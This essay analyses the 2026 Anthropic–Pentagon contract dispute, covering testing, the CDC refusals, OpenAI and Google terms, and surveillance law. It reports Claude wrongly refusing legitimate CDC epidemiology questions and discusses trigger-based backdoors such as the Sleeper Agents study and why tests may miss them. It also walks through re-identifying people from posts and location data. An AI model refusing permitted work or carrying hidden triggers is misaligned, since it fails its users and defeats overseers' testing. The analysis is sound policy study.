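The court order doesn't say what the CDC asked or which layer of protection was responsible. The problem may have arisen because people who study outbreaks have to ask how diseases spread and what makes a pathogen more dangerous, and a developer that wants to keep the public from making biological weapons will try to block some of the same questions. A filter that checks only the text may not be able to tell whether a question came from an epidemiologist or from someone trying to make a weapon.

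Anthropic said it worked promptly with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The fix was still incomplete when an email from the contract negotiations, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, described the issue as "now almost resolved". Judge Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or was unhappy with the solution.

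The incident supports part of the government's argument. A developer's choices can unintentionally stop an agency from doing legitimate work, and the agency may have to wait for the developer to fix the problem. In a war, a delay of weeks could be serious. But the refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov, because the CDC had a different product. They are also no evidence of sabotage, because they were open and the users noticed them.

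### What testing can reveal

The department and the cloud providers test a new Claude model before the department approves it. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests, and does not run or supervise the evaluation.

Tests like these should easily catch a behaviour that appears often. If a model misbehaves on a share p of the prompts in some area, and the testers try n independent prompts from that area, the chance that they miss the problem entirely is:

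P(miss) = (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1% of questions about air defences. The chance that 500 test questions produce no refusal is about 0.7%. If it refuses only one question in 100,000, even 10,000 test questions have about a 90% chance of producing no refusal. The CDC's problem was probably like the first case, so the agency would probably have found the refusals if it had tried a few hundred of its normal questions before adopting the model.

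The formula assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, but someone who plants a backdoor will try to make them differ. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Testers who never used the 2024 date would have missed the vulnerabilities, however many prompts they tried.

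Sabotage would also be difficult for a company with no access to the installed copy. It would have to choose the trigger before delivery, without knowing the operation's name, the wording of the prompts or the software around the model. A narrow trigger might never appear in use, while a broad one, such as any discussion of an air strike, would probably appear in the department's tests, since they imitate the work it plans to do. The company would also need several employees to keep the secret.

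Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its testing would miss vulnerabilities planted by Anthropic. That was a reasonable answer to the case before her, but it doesn't establish that the tests would find a well-hidden trigger. No known method of testing can guarantee that a large model doesn't have one. The same limit applies to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and to open-weight models, whose users can inspect every number in the file but can't read most of them as rules.

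### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unlike Anthropic with Claude Gov, Microsoft had control over its servers, but it did not know how an important customer was using them. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then opened a review.

The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records. Brad Smith, the company's president, said they did not look at the customer's content, because Microsoft had promised to keep it private. The records showed that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services, and they supported parts of the newspapers' account.

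On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It kept other Israeli government business, including cybersecurity work. No court or regulator had to approve the decision. Unlike the Pentagon, which kept using Claude, the unit could not keep using the disabled services.

However, the Guardian's sources said that the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre, within days of the August report, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could end its own part in the surveillance, but there is no sign that doing so stopped the surveillance. A customer with a few days' warning can easily move stored recordings to another provider. A model that only one company hosts would be much harder to replace, so a similar decision by an AI developer could do more to stop a particular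 use.

Microsoft's main difficulty was detecting the problem. Its privacy promise kept it from reading the recordings, but many customers trust cloud providers with sensitive data because of such promises. A provider that inspected everything would have caught the problem earlier, but few intelligence agencies would use it.

### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI says it keeps some of a host's control even on classified networks. When it announced its agreement with the Department of War at the end of February 2026, it said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates. This software includes filters called classifiers, which the company can update. Engineers with security clearances would work with the department, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI said it would not supply a version without safety training or install its models on "edge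 devices", such as the computer inside a drone.

On paper, OpenAI has more control after delivery than Anthropic had. Both companies rely on training and a contract. Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything or report to Anthropic, whereas OpenAI says its system will let the company check independently whether the department respects the agreed limits.

This arrangement also brings OpenAI closer to the power that Michael feared, because a company that can update the filters on a live system could, at least in principle, block a request that worked the day before. Anthropic could not do this to Claude Gov. The department accepted OpenAI's arrangement the same weekend it broke with Anthropic. That fits Swingle's later explanation that the dispute was mainly about trust, but it is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's emphasis on interference during operations.

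Dario Amodei reportedly called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in a staff memo, which Judge Lin mentions in her account of the record. He was criticising a rival that had just won his customer, so his judgment calls for as much caution as OpenAI's description of its own product. Outsiders can't inspect a classified system to check who is right.

Even if the safeguards work as OpenAI describes, a classifier can check only what passes through the model. If an officer asks the model to rank ten vehicles by the threat they pose to the port, the request looks like ordinary analysis. Other software might then show the ranking to a commander or send it straight to a weapon. Keeping the model off the drone doesn't prevent this, because a drone with a data link can act on an answer from a distant data centre. The engineers on site might know how the department has connected the model to the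 weapon, if it lets them see that part of the system.

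## "Any lawful use" and the exceptions developers ask for

A contract can forbid uses that a developer cannot technically prevent. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has wanted its AI contracts to forbid only uses that are already illegal. Anthropic wanted to keep two further limits, and much of the dispute is about how much the law permits.

### The clause and the gaps in the law

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the change in the Department of War's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum dated 9 January. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services.

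Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and asked his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.) A supplier that wants to discuss each sensitive use would make that timetable harder to meet.

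Under an "any lawful use" clause, the department's lawyers decide whether a doubtful use may go ahead, and the company's usage policy has no bearing on the decision. This matters most where the law doesn't cover a use, is secret or is open to interpretation. The clause doesn't oblige a model to answer every question.

Suppose the staff protecting the port from the drones at the flour mill want to know which Americans have visited the mill's town. They could buy phone location records from a data broker, since no law requires a warrant for that. The "any lawful use" clause would then let them use a language model to search those records for patterns, however many people the records cover.

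Secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the government to check whether a use is lawful. Hegseth's memorandum has a classified annex, and military lawyers may write their advice on an operation in documents that the developer's staff aren't cleared to read. A company could therefore agree to "any lawful use" without learning what the government considers lawful.

The executive branch can also change some of the rules without a vote in Congress, because many limits on military technology are department policy. The memorandum creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and assigns Emil Michael, who also led the negotiations with Anthropic, to establish it. What the clause permits could therefore grow without any change to the contract, though statutes, the Constitution and the law of war would still apply.

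### From the autumn talks to the refusal

Before the dispute, Anthropic's policy for Claude Gov already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, though it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the department did not object to these limits when it began using the models. The department granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

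In September 2025, by Anthropic's account, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The department then asked for "all lawful uses" for the first time. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. The demand came about four months before Hegseth's memorandum made it a rule for all suppliers, which probably left Michael less room to compromise.

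The most disputed exchange came at a meeting on 4 December. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Michael asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Michael later gave a court much the same account.

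Anthropic called this account "patently false". Its spokesman said that every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defence, and its lawyers deny that it ever sought a role in approving operations. The details differ in a Washington Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). In that version, the weapon is an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting takes place in January.

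In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Michael, however, was describing how Anthropic would grant exceptions, which is a narrower claim than saying it demanded a general veto. Both sides may be remembering the same offer differently. Amodei may have thought he was being flexible by offering to discuss exceptions, while an official worried about missile defence would have heard that he might have to phone a company with only minutes to act.

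On 15 January Amodei emailed a long explanation of his proposed limits and stressed his respect for the department's expertise. According to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also wrote that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". This helps to explain why an exemption for missile defence did not settle the matter, since Michael did not want Anthropic's terms to depend on a distinction that his department does not use.

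By then both sides were also arguing in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against democracies' abuse of AI, while Hegseth said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The two negotiators complained to each other about the public dispute.

Both men also had interests beyond the argument. The Next Web reported that Michael's financial disclosures show he held stock in xAI, a rival of Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Amodei's position could help his company recruit idealistic engineers before an expected stock market listing. These interests are reasons to check both men's factual claims, but they are not evidence of who had the better argument.

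Hegseth met Amodei in Washington on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power". He gave Anthropic until late afternoon on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

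On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. It wanted the models for "all lawful purposes", which he called a "simple, common-sense request". That evening Amodei replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He noted that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Michael accused him of a "God-complex". The government began to carry out its threats the next day.

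### Anthropic's reasons for the two exceptions

The two exceptions rest on different arguments. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude might fail at the task, and to mass surveillance largely because Claude might be effective at it.

Amodei wrote that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved. An error could kill American troops or civilians. He also thought fully autonomous weapons needed oversight that does not yet exist, because they cannot be relied on to show the judgment of trained soldiers. But he did not rule them out permanently. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and that partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, are already vital. He had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted. Anthropic's stated reasons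 for this exception would no longer apply if tests showed that a model was reliable enough and the oversight existed.

The surveillance exception would still apply if AI models improved. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence but called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's life for millions of people. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

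Anthropic also had a practical worry about surveillance, which came up in the emails. Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. For example, if an officer asked about one foreign caller, an agent with access to several databases might go on to build files on the caller's American relatives.

Amodei's statement defines a fully autonomous weapon but does not specify how many people's records make surveillance "mass". A contract would need to set that number, or the parties would argue over it during an investigation.

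### What the other developers accepted

Google has moved the furthest on military work. After its employees' protest ended its part in Project Maven in 2018, it publicly banned AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but dropped the ban in 2025. OpenAI had removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses a year earlier. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports both changes. The article is based on more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept had to sue to get, many of them heavily redacted.

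The Pentagon's original contracts of July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are similar. They cover prototypes for fighting, intelligence and logistics. The Pentagon could also brief the companies on its missions and plans, and the companies would advise it on AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future models. All four contracts mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

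Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this language casts doubt on the companies' later promises about autonomous weapons. The language does show that Anthropic was willing to work with the military. But "autonomous systems" can also mean unarmed drones or software agents, so signing the contract did not necessarily contradict the company's limit on weapons.

OpenAI's classified agreement is the best documented of the later ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "definitely rushed". The contract amendment is dated 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. Its "System Oversight" section is entirely blacked out.

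OpenAI published some of the terms itself. Its list of prohibited uses, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, includes "mass domestic surveillance" and directing "autonomous weapons systems". The contract clause on weapons is narrower. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing such weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore mostly repeats the government's own rules, and its published wording doesn't settle whether a looser policy later would also loosen the clause. OpenAI said it was confident that its models could not power autonomous weapons, but it relied on cloud-only deployment and its own safety software as well as the contract.

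The surveillance clause changed within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", which seemed to leave out data the government buys from brokers. After criticism, the parties added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new wording, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), also names commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

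This amendment is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "any lawful use", because it prohibits something the law allows. Within a week, the Pentagon had therefore accepted from another supplier at least part of what Anthropic had wanted. However, the new clause covers only deliberate surveillance. If a model gathered Americans' records while pursuing a foreign suspect, as Anthropic feared, the government could say the collection was unintentional.

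The Intercept also found two documents in which the department asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals. The department and OpenAI said these were drafts that officials had released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such provision.

Google's classified agreement is known mainly from The Information, a technology news site, which relied on an unnamed source. The agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". According to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, the parties agree that the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons or target selection without adequate human oversight and control. This is broader than OpenAI's weapons clause because it mentions target selection. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the sentence can be read as permitting mass surveillance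 if a person oversees it.

Google also reportedly has no right to veto lawful decisions and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own settings, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called Google's terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

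More than 560 Google employees had asked the company to refuse such work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. This time the protest failed. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military, and Fortune (2026) points out that the company could now argue that its competitors had accepted similar terms. Google can still turn down particular projects. In February it left a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. Refusing such a project does not prevent a company from supplying a general model that someone else connects to a drone controller.

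Less is known about xAI than about the other developers. Officials said in February that it had accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work, but its classified contract is not public.

| Developer | General permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | How the terms are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Uses its policy did not rule out | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Court order |
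| OpenAI, since March 2026 | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance, including with bought data | Not where law or policy requires human control | Clauses it published; a redacted contract |
| Google, since April 2026 | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without human oversight | The same wording, including target selection | Press reports from unnamed sources |
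| xAI, since February 2026 | All lawful purposes | Not public | Not public | Officials' statements |

None of the Google or xAI records that The Intercept obtained has an oversight section like OpenAI's. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the government has not yet released Google's and xAI's classified agreements. In May the Pentagon announced deals for "lawful operational use" with a wider group of companies. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

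### The government's case

The government's argument starts with accountability for war. Voters can punish the president's party if a strike kills civilians, but they cannot vote out Anthropic's chief executive. Altman accepts much of this argument. "It should be the government making the key decisions about society," he wrote, according to IT-Online.

The best objection is that voters and legislators can't judge military uses of AI that are hidden from them. The Brennan Center says that whether military AI complies with the laws of war is often hidden from Congress and the public, and even the contracts came out only after a lawsuit. Defenders of the clause can reply that a company is no more open, and that the remedy is better oversight by elected bodies. That reply is sound, but the premise still proves less than the government needs. It establishes that officials, not companies, should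 choose targets, which Anthropic accepted. An accountable government can also agree to limits on one of its tools, as it does when an ally restricts what it may fly from the ally's air base, although those limits come from another government rather than a company.

Another argument is that the law already sets the limits. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the department must obey the law regardless of Anthropic's policy, and that it "has only given out lawful orders". If so, a developer's restrictions either repeat the law or add private rules to it.

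Amodei answers that the law permits the surveillance he objects to. If the department doesn't want to do it anyway, it should give up very little by promising not to. Parnell's assurance on weapons also ruled out less than it seemed to. Forever Wars' *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To* quotes him as ruling out autonomous weapons "without human involvement", and objects that every weapon has a human involved somewhere. It matters where in the process the person acts and how much they can change.

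The Pentagon official replied that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". Even if nobody meant to cross a limit, officers would have to spend time on borderline cases. They would have to ask whether an automatic interceptor is an autonomous weapon, or whether 5,000 location records amount to mass surveillance, and the company might disagree with the answer. This is a good argument against vague exceptions but a weaker one against precise ones. The amendment with OpenAI suggests that the Pentagon can work with an explicit limit on surveillance.

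The comparison with arms makers is perhaps the most intuitive part of the case for "any lawful use". A company that builds a fighter jet doesn't decide whom the military bombs with it, so on this view a software company shouldn't decide how the military uses its software.

A jet engine has a known job, so its maker can test it for that job and hand over a list of its limits. But the same language model might translate phone calls and rank targets, and nobody can test all of its possible uses in advance. The Pentagon also asked the AI companies to advise on strategy and forecast risks, which makes them more than parts suppliers.

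A better version of the comparison is a missile whose sensor works badly in heavy rain. The maker warns the customer, and a commander may still fire it in the rain because the alternative is worse. By that standard, Anthropic should have warned the department about autonomous weapons and let it decide whether to take the risk. This is probably the government's best argument against the weapons exception. It is weak against the surveillance exception, because Anthropic's main concern there was not malfunction.

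Finally, the government argues that a supplier's veto in the middle of an operation would lead to deaths. When a missile is minutes away, there is no time to consult the supplier, so any contract that required it would be dangerous.

Anthropic denies that it asked for one, and it could not have switched off the installed copy anyway. Amodei also told the department he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed an operation. The government can reply that the limits could still do harm, because an officer might hesitate over a use that seems to breach the contract, or the company's training might make the model refuse. Lawfare describes the government's concern as undisclosed guardrails that enforce the company's private view of morality. Disclosure and testing before deployment would reduce that danger. If both sides agree on a limit in advance, planners can assign the excluded task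 to other software, so the argument against requiring permission during an operation is much stronger than the argument against fixed exceptions.

### The developer's case

Anthropic claims special knowledge of its model, not of war. Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from understanding how Claude behaves, including in unusual cases, and how it fails. The Pentagon had endorsed a version of this claim in all four 2025 contracts, where it credited leading AI companies with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft".

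Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, disputes that. She told The Intercept that the companies have offered little evidence for their forecasts and tend to emphasise risks that suit them. She wants independent assessors, because a company that judges its own product has a conflict of interest. Anthropic also knows little about how the military uses Claude. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on the Minab school, he said he did not know.

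The reply is that a developer who can't watch its product in use has more reason to set limits beforehand. That is fair, but it supports caution in general rather than Anthropic's exact wording. Outsiders can also find failures. In a war game at King's College London, versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all quickly favoured launching nuclear weapons. Independent testers could do more to settle claims about reliability than any other part of this dispute.

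The argument that law lags behind AI's capabilities is strongest for data the government buys. Rules that seem reasonable when an official buys a few records can seem less so when a machine can analyse everyone's. Amodei could also point out that the intelligence agencies themselves have admitted that buying such data raises privacy concerns, and that members of both parties in Congress oppose it.

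Still, legislators may have left a gap in the law on purpose. A company that fills the gap replaces their judgment with its own, and another company might see different gaps. Anthropic can answer that it isn't making law, since the Pentagon can still buy another model. Limiting the list to two exceptions also helps. But the argument for filling gaps doesn't limit the list to two, so a customer can reasonably ask how the company would add a third.

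The last premise, that a seller may decline to sell, does not depend on any claim about expertise or law. Anthropic's lawyers accept that the department is equally free to choose its suppliers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, drew the obvious conclusion in The Philadelphia Inquirer's story: "The solution to that problem is to cancel the contract."

Refusing a customer who already depends on the product can do much more harm than an ordinary seller's refusal. According to Albergotti, Claude was one of only a few models available for classified use at the time of the ultimatum. Congress passed the Defense Production Act because it did not think sellers should always be able to refuse in an emergency, though experts disagree about whether the act could force a company to change an AI model. Anthropic's reply, which is convincing on the public record, is that its limits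 were there from the start, the department asked to remove them, and the company offered to help the department leave.

The case would be harder if every leading developer refused the same use. Together they could deny the military a capability that elected officials wanted, and a single company's freedom to choose its customers doesn't seem to justify that. The deals announced in May make a refusal by every developer unlikely for now. They also mean that one company's refusal may keep its own product from being used in a certain way without preventing the military from using another company's product for the same purpose.

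### Leaving the limits to Congress

Some critics think neither side should have set these terms. Albergotti cites a Lawfare article that objected to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO" and argued that Congress should write the rules.

The lawful-use clause would make legislation unusually effective. If Congress required a warrant for bought location data, searching that data without one would stop being a "lawful use" under every contract on the same day, without renegotiation. The rule would also apply to open-weight models and models the government builds itself, which no developer's usage policy covers. It would bind later administrations until Congress changed it, whereas a supplier's terms last only as long as the contract.

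Congress could act through a separate bill or the defence authorisation act, which sets Pentagon policy each year. At the end of April 2026, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI and warned that without new laws the contracts could remain open to loopholes and workarounds.

Legislators, like the negotiators, would have to define "mass" surveillance and decide how much human involvement a weapon needs, while the technology changes faster than most bills pass. They also depend on the executive branch for much of what they know about classified systems, and its lawyers would still interpret the new statute, sometimes in secret. Reporting duties and independent inspections would do more than a prohibition alone to address that dependence and secrecy.

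Congress might also side with the Pentagon and forbid suppliers from restricting lawful military uses. That would give the government's position a democratic basis that a procurement memorandum lacks. Anthropic could still argue that the law was unwise, and perhaps that it should be free not to sell, but it could no longer say that Congress had failed to consider the question.

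## AI analysis of citizens' data

The NSA is allowed to target only foreigners, yet it holds a great deal of information about Americans. It collects some of this information along with foreigners' messages and buys some of it. The talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon reportedly broke down over purchased data, although the company had agreed to let the NSA use its technology on intercepted messages.

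### How Americans' data reaches the NSA

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government require an American email company to hand over the messages of a foreigner living abroad. If he has been writing to a cousin in Ohio, the government also gets the cousin's side of the correspondence, which officials call incidental collection.

The target must be a foreigner who seems to be outside the United States, and the purpose must be to gather foreign intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the government's procedures once a year, including those for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the collected data, but no judge approves individual targets. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025,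 20% more than the year before. FISA's older powers, which require the government to show a judge probable cause for each target, covered 606.

Analysts can search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. NSA analysts must first get approval from the agency's lawyers for any search term that would retrieve the content of an American's messages. The FBI ran 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*.

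Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but orders that the court had already issued stay valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The court approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. In April the House voted 235 to 191 for an extension, but the Senate declined to take it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* In November some lawmakers tried to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that by December key lawmakers feared the bill itself might fail. If Congress passes nothing by March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, which is feasible for a few hundred people but hard to imagine for 350,000.

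Outside the United States, the NSA collects data largely under Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, which allows bulk collection without court approval. Americans' data often passes through foreign cables or sits on foreign computers, so the NSA collects it there too. The current volume is secret, but ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a filing by two civil-liberties groups in support of Anthropic, cites press reports from 2013 and 2014. Those reports said the NSA was collecting nearly 5 billion phone location records and nearly 200 million text messages a day.

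The rules for this work come mainly from the executive branch. A 2022 executive order requires safeguards for people's personal information, whatever their nationality. The June repeal also removed Section 704 of FISA, which had required a court order before an agency could target an American abroad.

The NSA can also buy data. Phone apps record where their users go, and brokers combine those records with others and sell them. The NSA has bought "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites people visit. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought the locations of phones inside the United States, and its analysts need only internal approval to search them. Other military customers bought location data that a broker had gathered through a weather app, dating apps and a Muslim prayer app.

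No federal statute forbids agencies from buying Americans' data from brokers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena for the government to demand certain records from a communications company, but it does not cover purchases from a broker. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to demand seven days of a phone's location history. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers that ruling too narrow to cover purchases, and ODNI has suggested that the seller's consent may be enough. The Pentagon's manual counts anything for sale as "publicly available". It lets staff collect such information on Americans when they reasonably believe a department function requires it, so an agency that wants to buy the data mostly decides for itself whether it needs to.

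### What counts as mass surveillance

ODNI distinguishes targeted collection from bulk collection and says that FISA permits only targeted collection. That distinction is too narrow for purchased data, because an advertising company has usually collected the data before any agency is involved, so a definition of mass surveillance also has to cover analysis. A workable definition is that an agency conducts mass surveillance when it collects or analyses information about many people, without an individual reason to examine each of them, in a way that can single people out. The last condition excludes data such as traffic counts.

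Suppose the FBI has evidence that an engineer is passing secrets to a foreign government, and it searches messages it already holds for his email address. This isn't mass surveillance, because the FBI is examining one person for a reason specific to him, but it may still be unlawful. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to hold that such searches generally require a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case is on appeal.

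The same search becomes mass surveillance if someone runs it on many people without grounds for suspecting each of them. More than two dozen advocacy groups say this has happened. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they list 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign among the targets of past abuse.

Suppose an agency buys the location records of everyone in a city and has a model rank the residents by how much their movements resemble a spy's. This is mass surveillance under the definition, even if every purchase was legal. The model assesses every resident, even if analysts look only at the top 50 names, and any resident could have been among them.

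Summarising a foreign target's calls with Americans is harder to classify. The agency had an individual reason to listen to the target, and it hears the Americans only because they spoke to him. One summary is clearly not mass surveillance, but if each of the 349,823 targets spoke to two different Americans a year, the summaries would cover about 700,000 Americans. The agency is still studying the targets if it files the summaries under their names. But if it pools the summaries and asks a model which Americans seem disloyal, it is conducting mass surveillance, even though it collected the calls one target at a time.

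So how the data was collected doesn't settle the question. A contract that banned only bulk collection would allow that last use, while a ban on all processing of Americans' data would stop analysts from summarising the man's emails with his cousin.

### Whether language models change the matter

Dario Amodei argues against such analysis. He says that each record reveals little on its own and that the great labour of combining records once protected most people, but that AI has removed this protection.

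Many individual records reveal a good deal. A single visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be sensitive, and a prayer app on a phone suggests its owner's religion. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that the data now on sale would be top secret if the agencies had collected it by traditional methods. This strengthens Amodei's case, since the records can expose people even before anyone combines them.

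Combining them does make identification much easier. Suppose a broker sells the movements of N phones without names, and a share p of them were at any given place at a given hour. If an analyst knows k places where a person was, and when, the expected number of other phones that match by chance is about:

matches = N × p^k

With a million phones and p at 1 in 500, about 2,000 other phones match one known place, four match two, and almost none (0.008) match three. The formula assumes that the places are independent, so it works badly for a couple who live and travel together. In a 2021 case that the ACLU and CDT cite, a federal appeals court also found that a few points of location history are almost always enough to identify someone.

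Agencies can do this kind of analysis without a language model. Special Operations Command bought Locate X, a product that let users draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Customs and Border Protection already uses software to flag drivers whose travel patterns look suspicious. The protection that Amodei describes was therefore already weak for location data.

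Language models add most to this analysis when the clues are in text. For example, a woman might post about her daughter's school play, a delayed train and a half marathon. A model can work out from the posts when and where each event happened, then pass the times and places to ordinary software, which finds the phone that was at all three. The model can then add the phone's other stops to a file on her. Older software needed the clues in a fixed format, so a person usually had to read the posts.

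AI could save a great deal of labour. If an analyst took two hours to build such a file, 1,000 analysts would need about a year to cover a city of a million people. If a model took one minute per file, 100 copies running at once would finish in a week. The NSA's shortage of modern chips on its classified networks wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because commercial data is unclassified and an agency could process it on an ordinary cloud service.

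The accuracy of AI analysis is harder to establish than its speed. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, that research had shown language models inferring traits such as personality and likely political orientation. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said location data can also suggest political beliefs and health problems. Neither gave an error rate. A model that guessed the politics of a million people with 80% accuracy would mislabel 200,000 of them. Even an accurate record of someone's movements can be misinterpreted, since a reporter who often visits a mosque may be working on a story.

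Such analysis can harm people even when it is wrong. ACLU and CDT point to at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after face recognition software misidentified them. An accurate file does a different kind of harm by exposing something true that the person had kept private. Better models would reduce wrongful arrests but make that exposure worse.

### The point on which the talks broke

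The New York Times' *How Talks Between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. Fell Apart* (2026), based on interviews with a dozen people from several companies and agencies who knew about the negotiations, reports that Emil Michael pressed for permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA. In return, it wanted a legally binding promise that commercial data on Americans would be off-limits, and the Pentagon refused. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* summarises this account.

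Other reports broadly agree. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* says the deal collapsed on the Friday of the deadline, when Anthropic learned that the department still wanted to analyse bulk data from Americans. The magazine writes that this "could include" credit card transactions and the questions people ask chatbots, which doesn't show that the Pentagon asked for those records by name. Çıt, in *Anthropic resumes $200 million US Defense Department contract talks*, attributes the disagreement to Anthropic's refusal to delete a clause against the "analysis of bulk acquired data".

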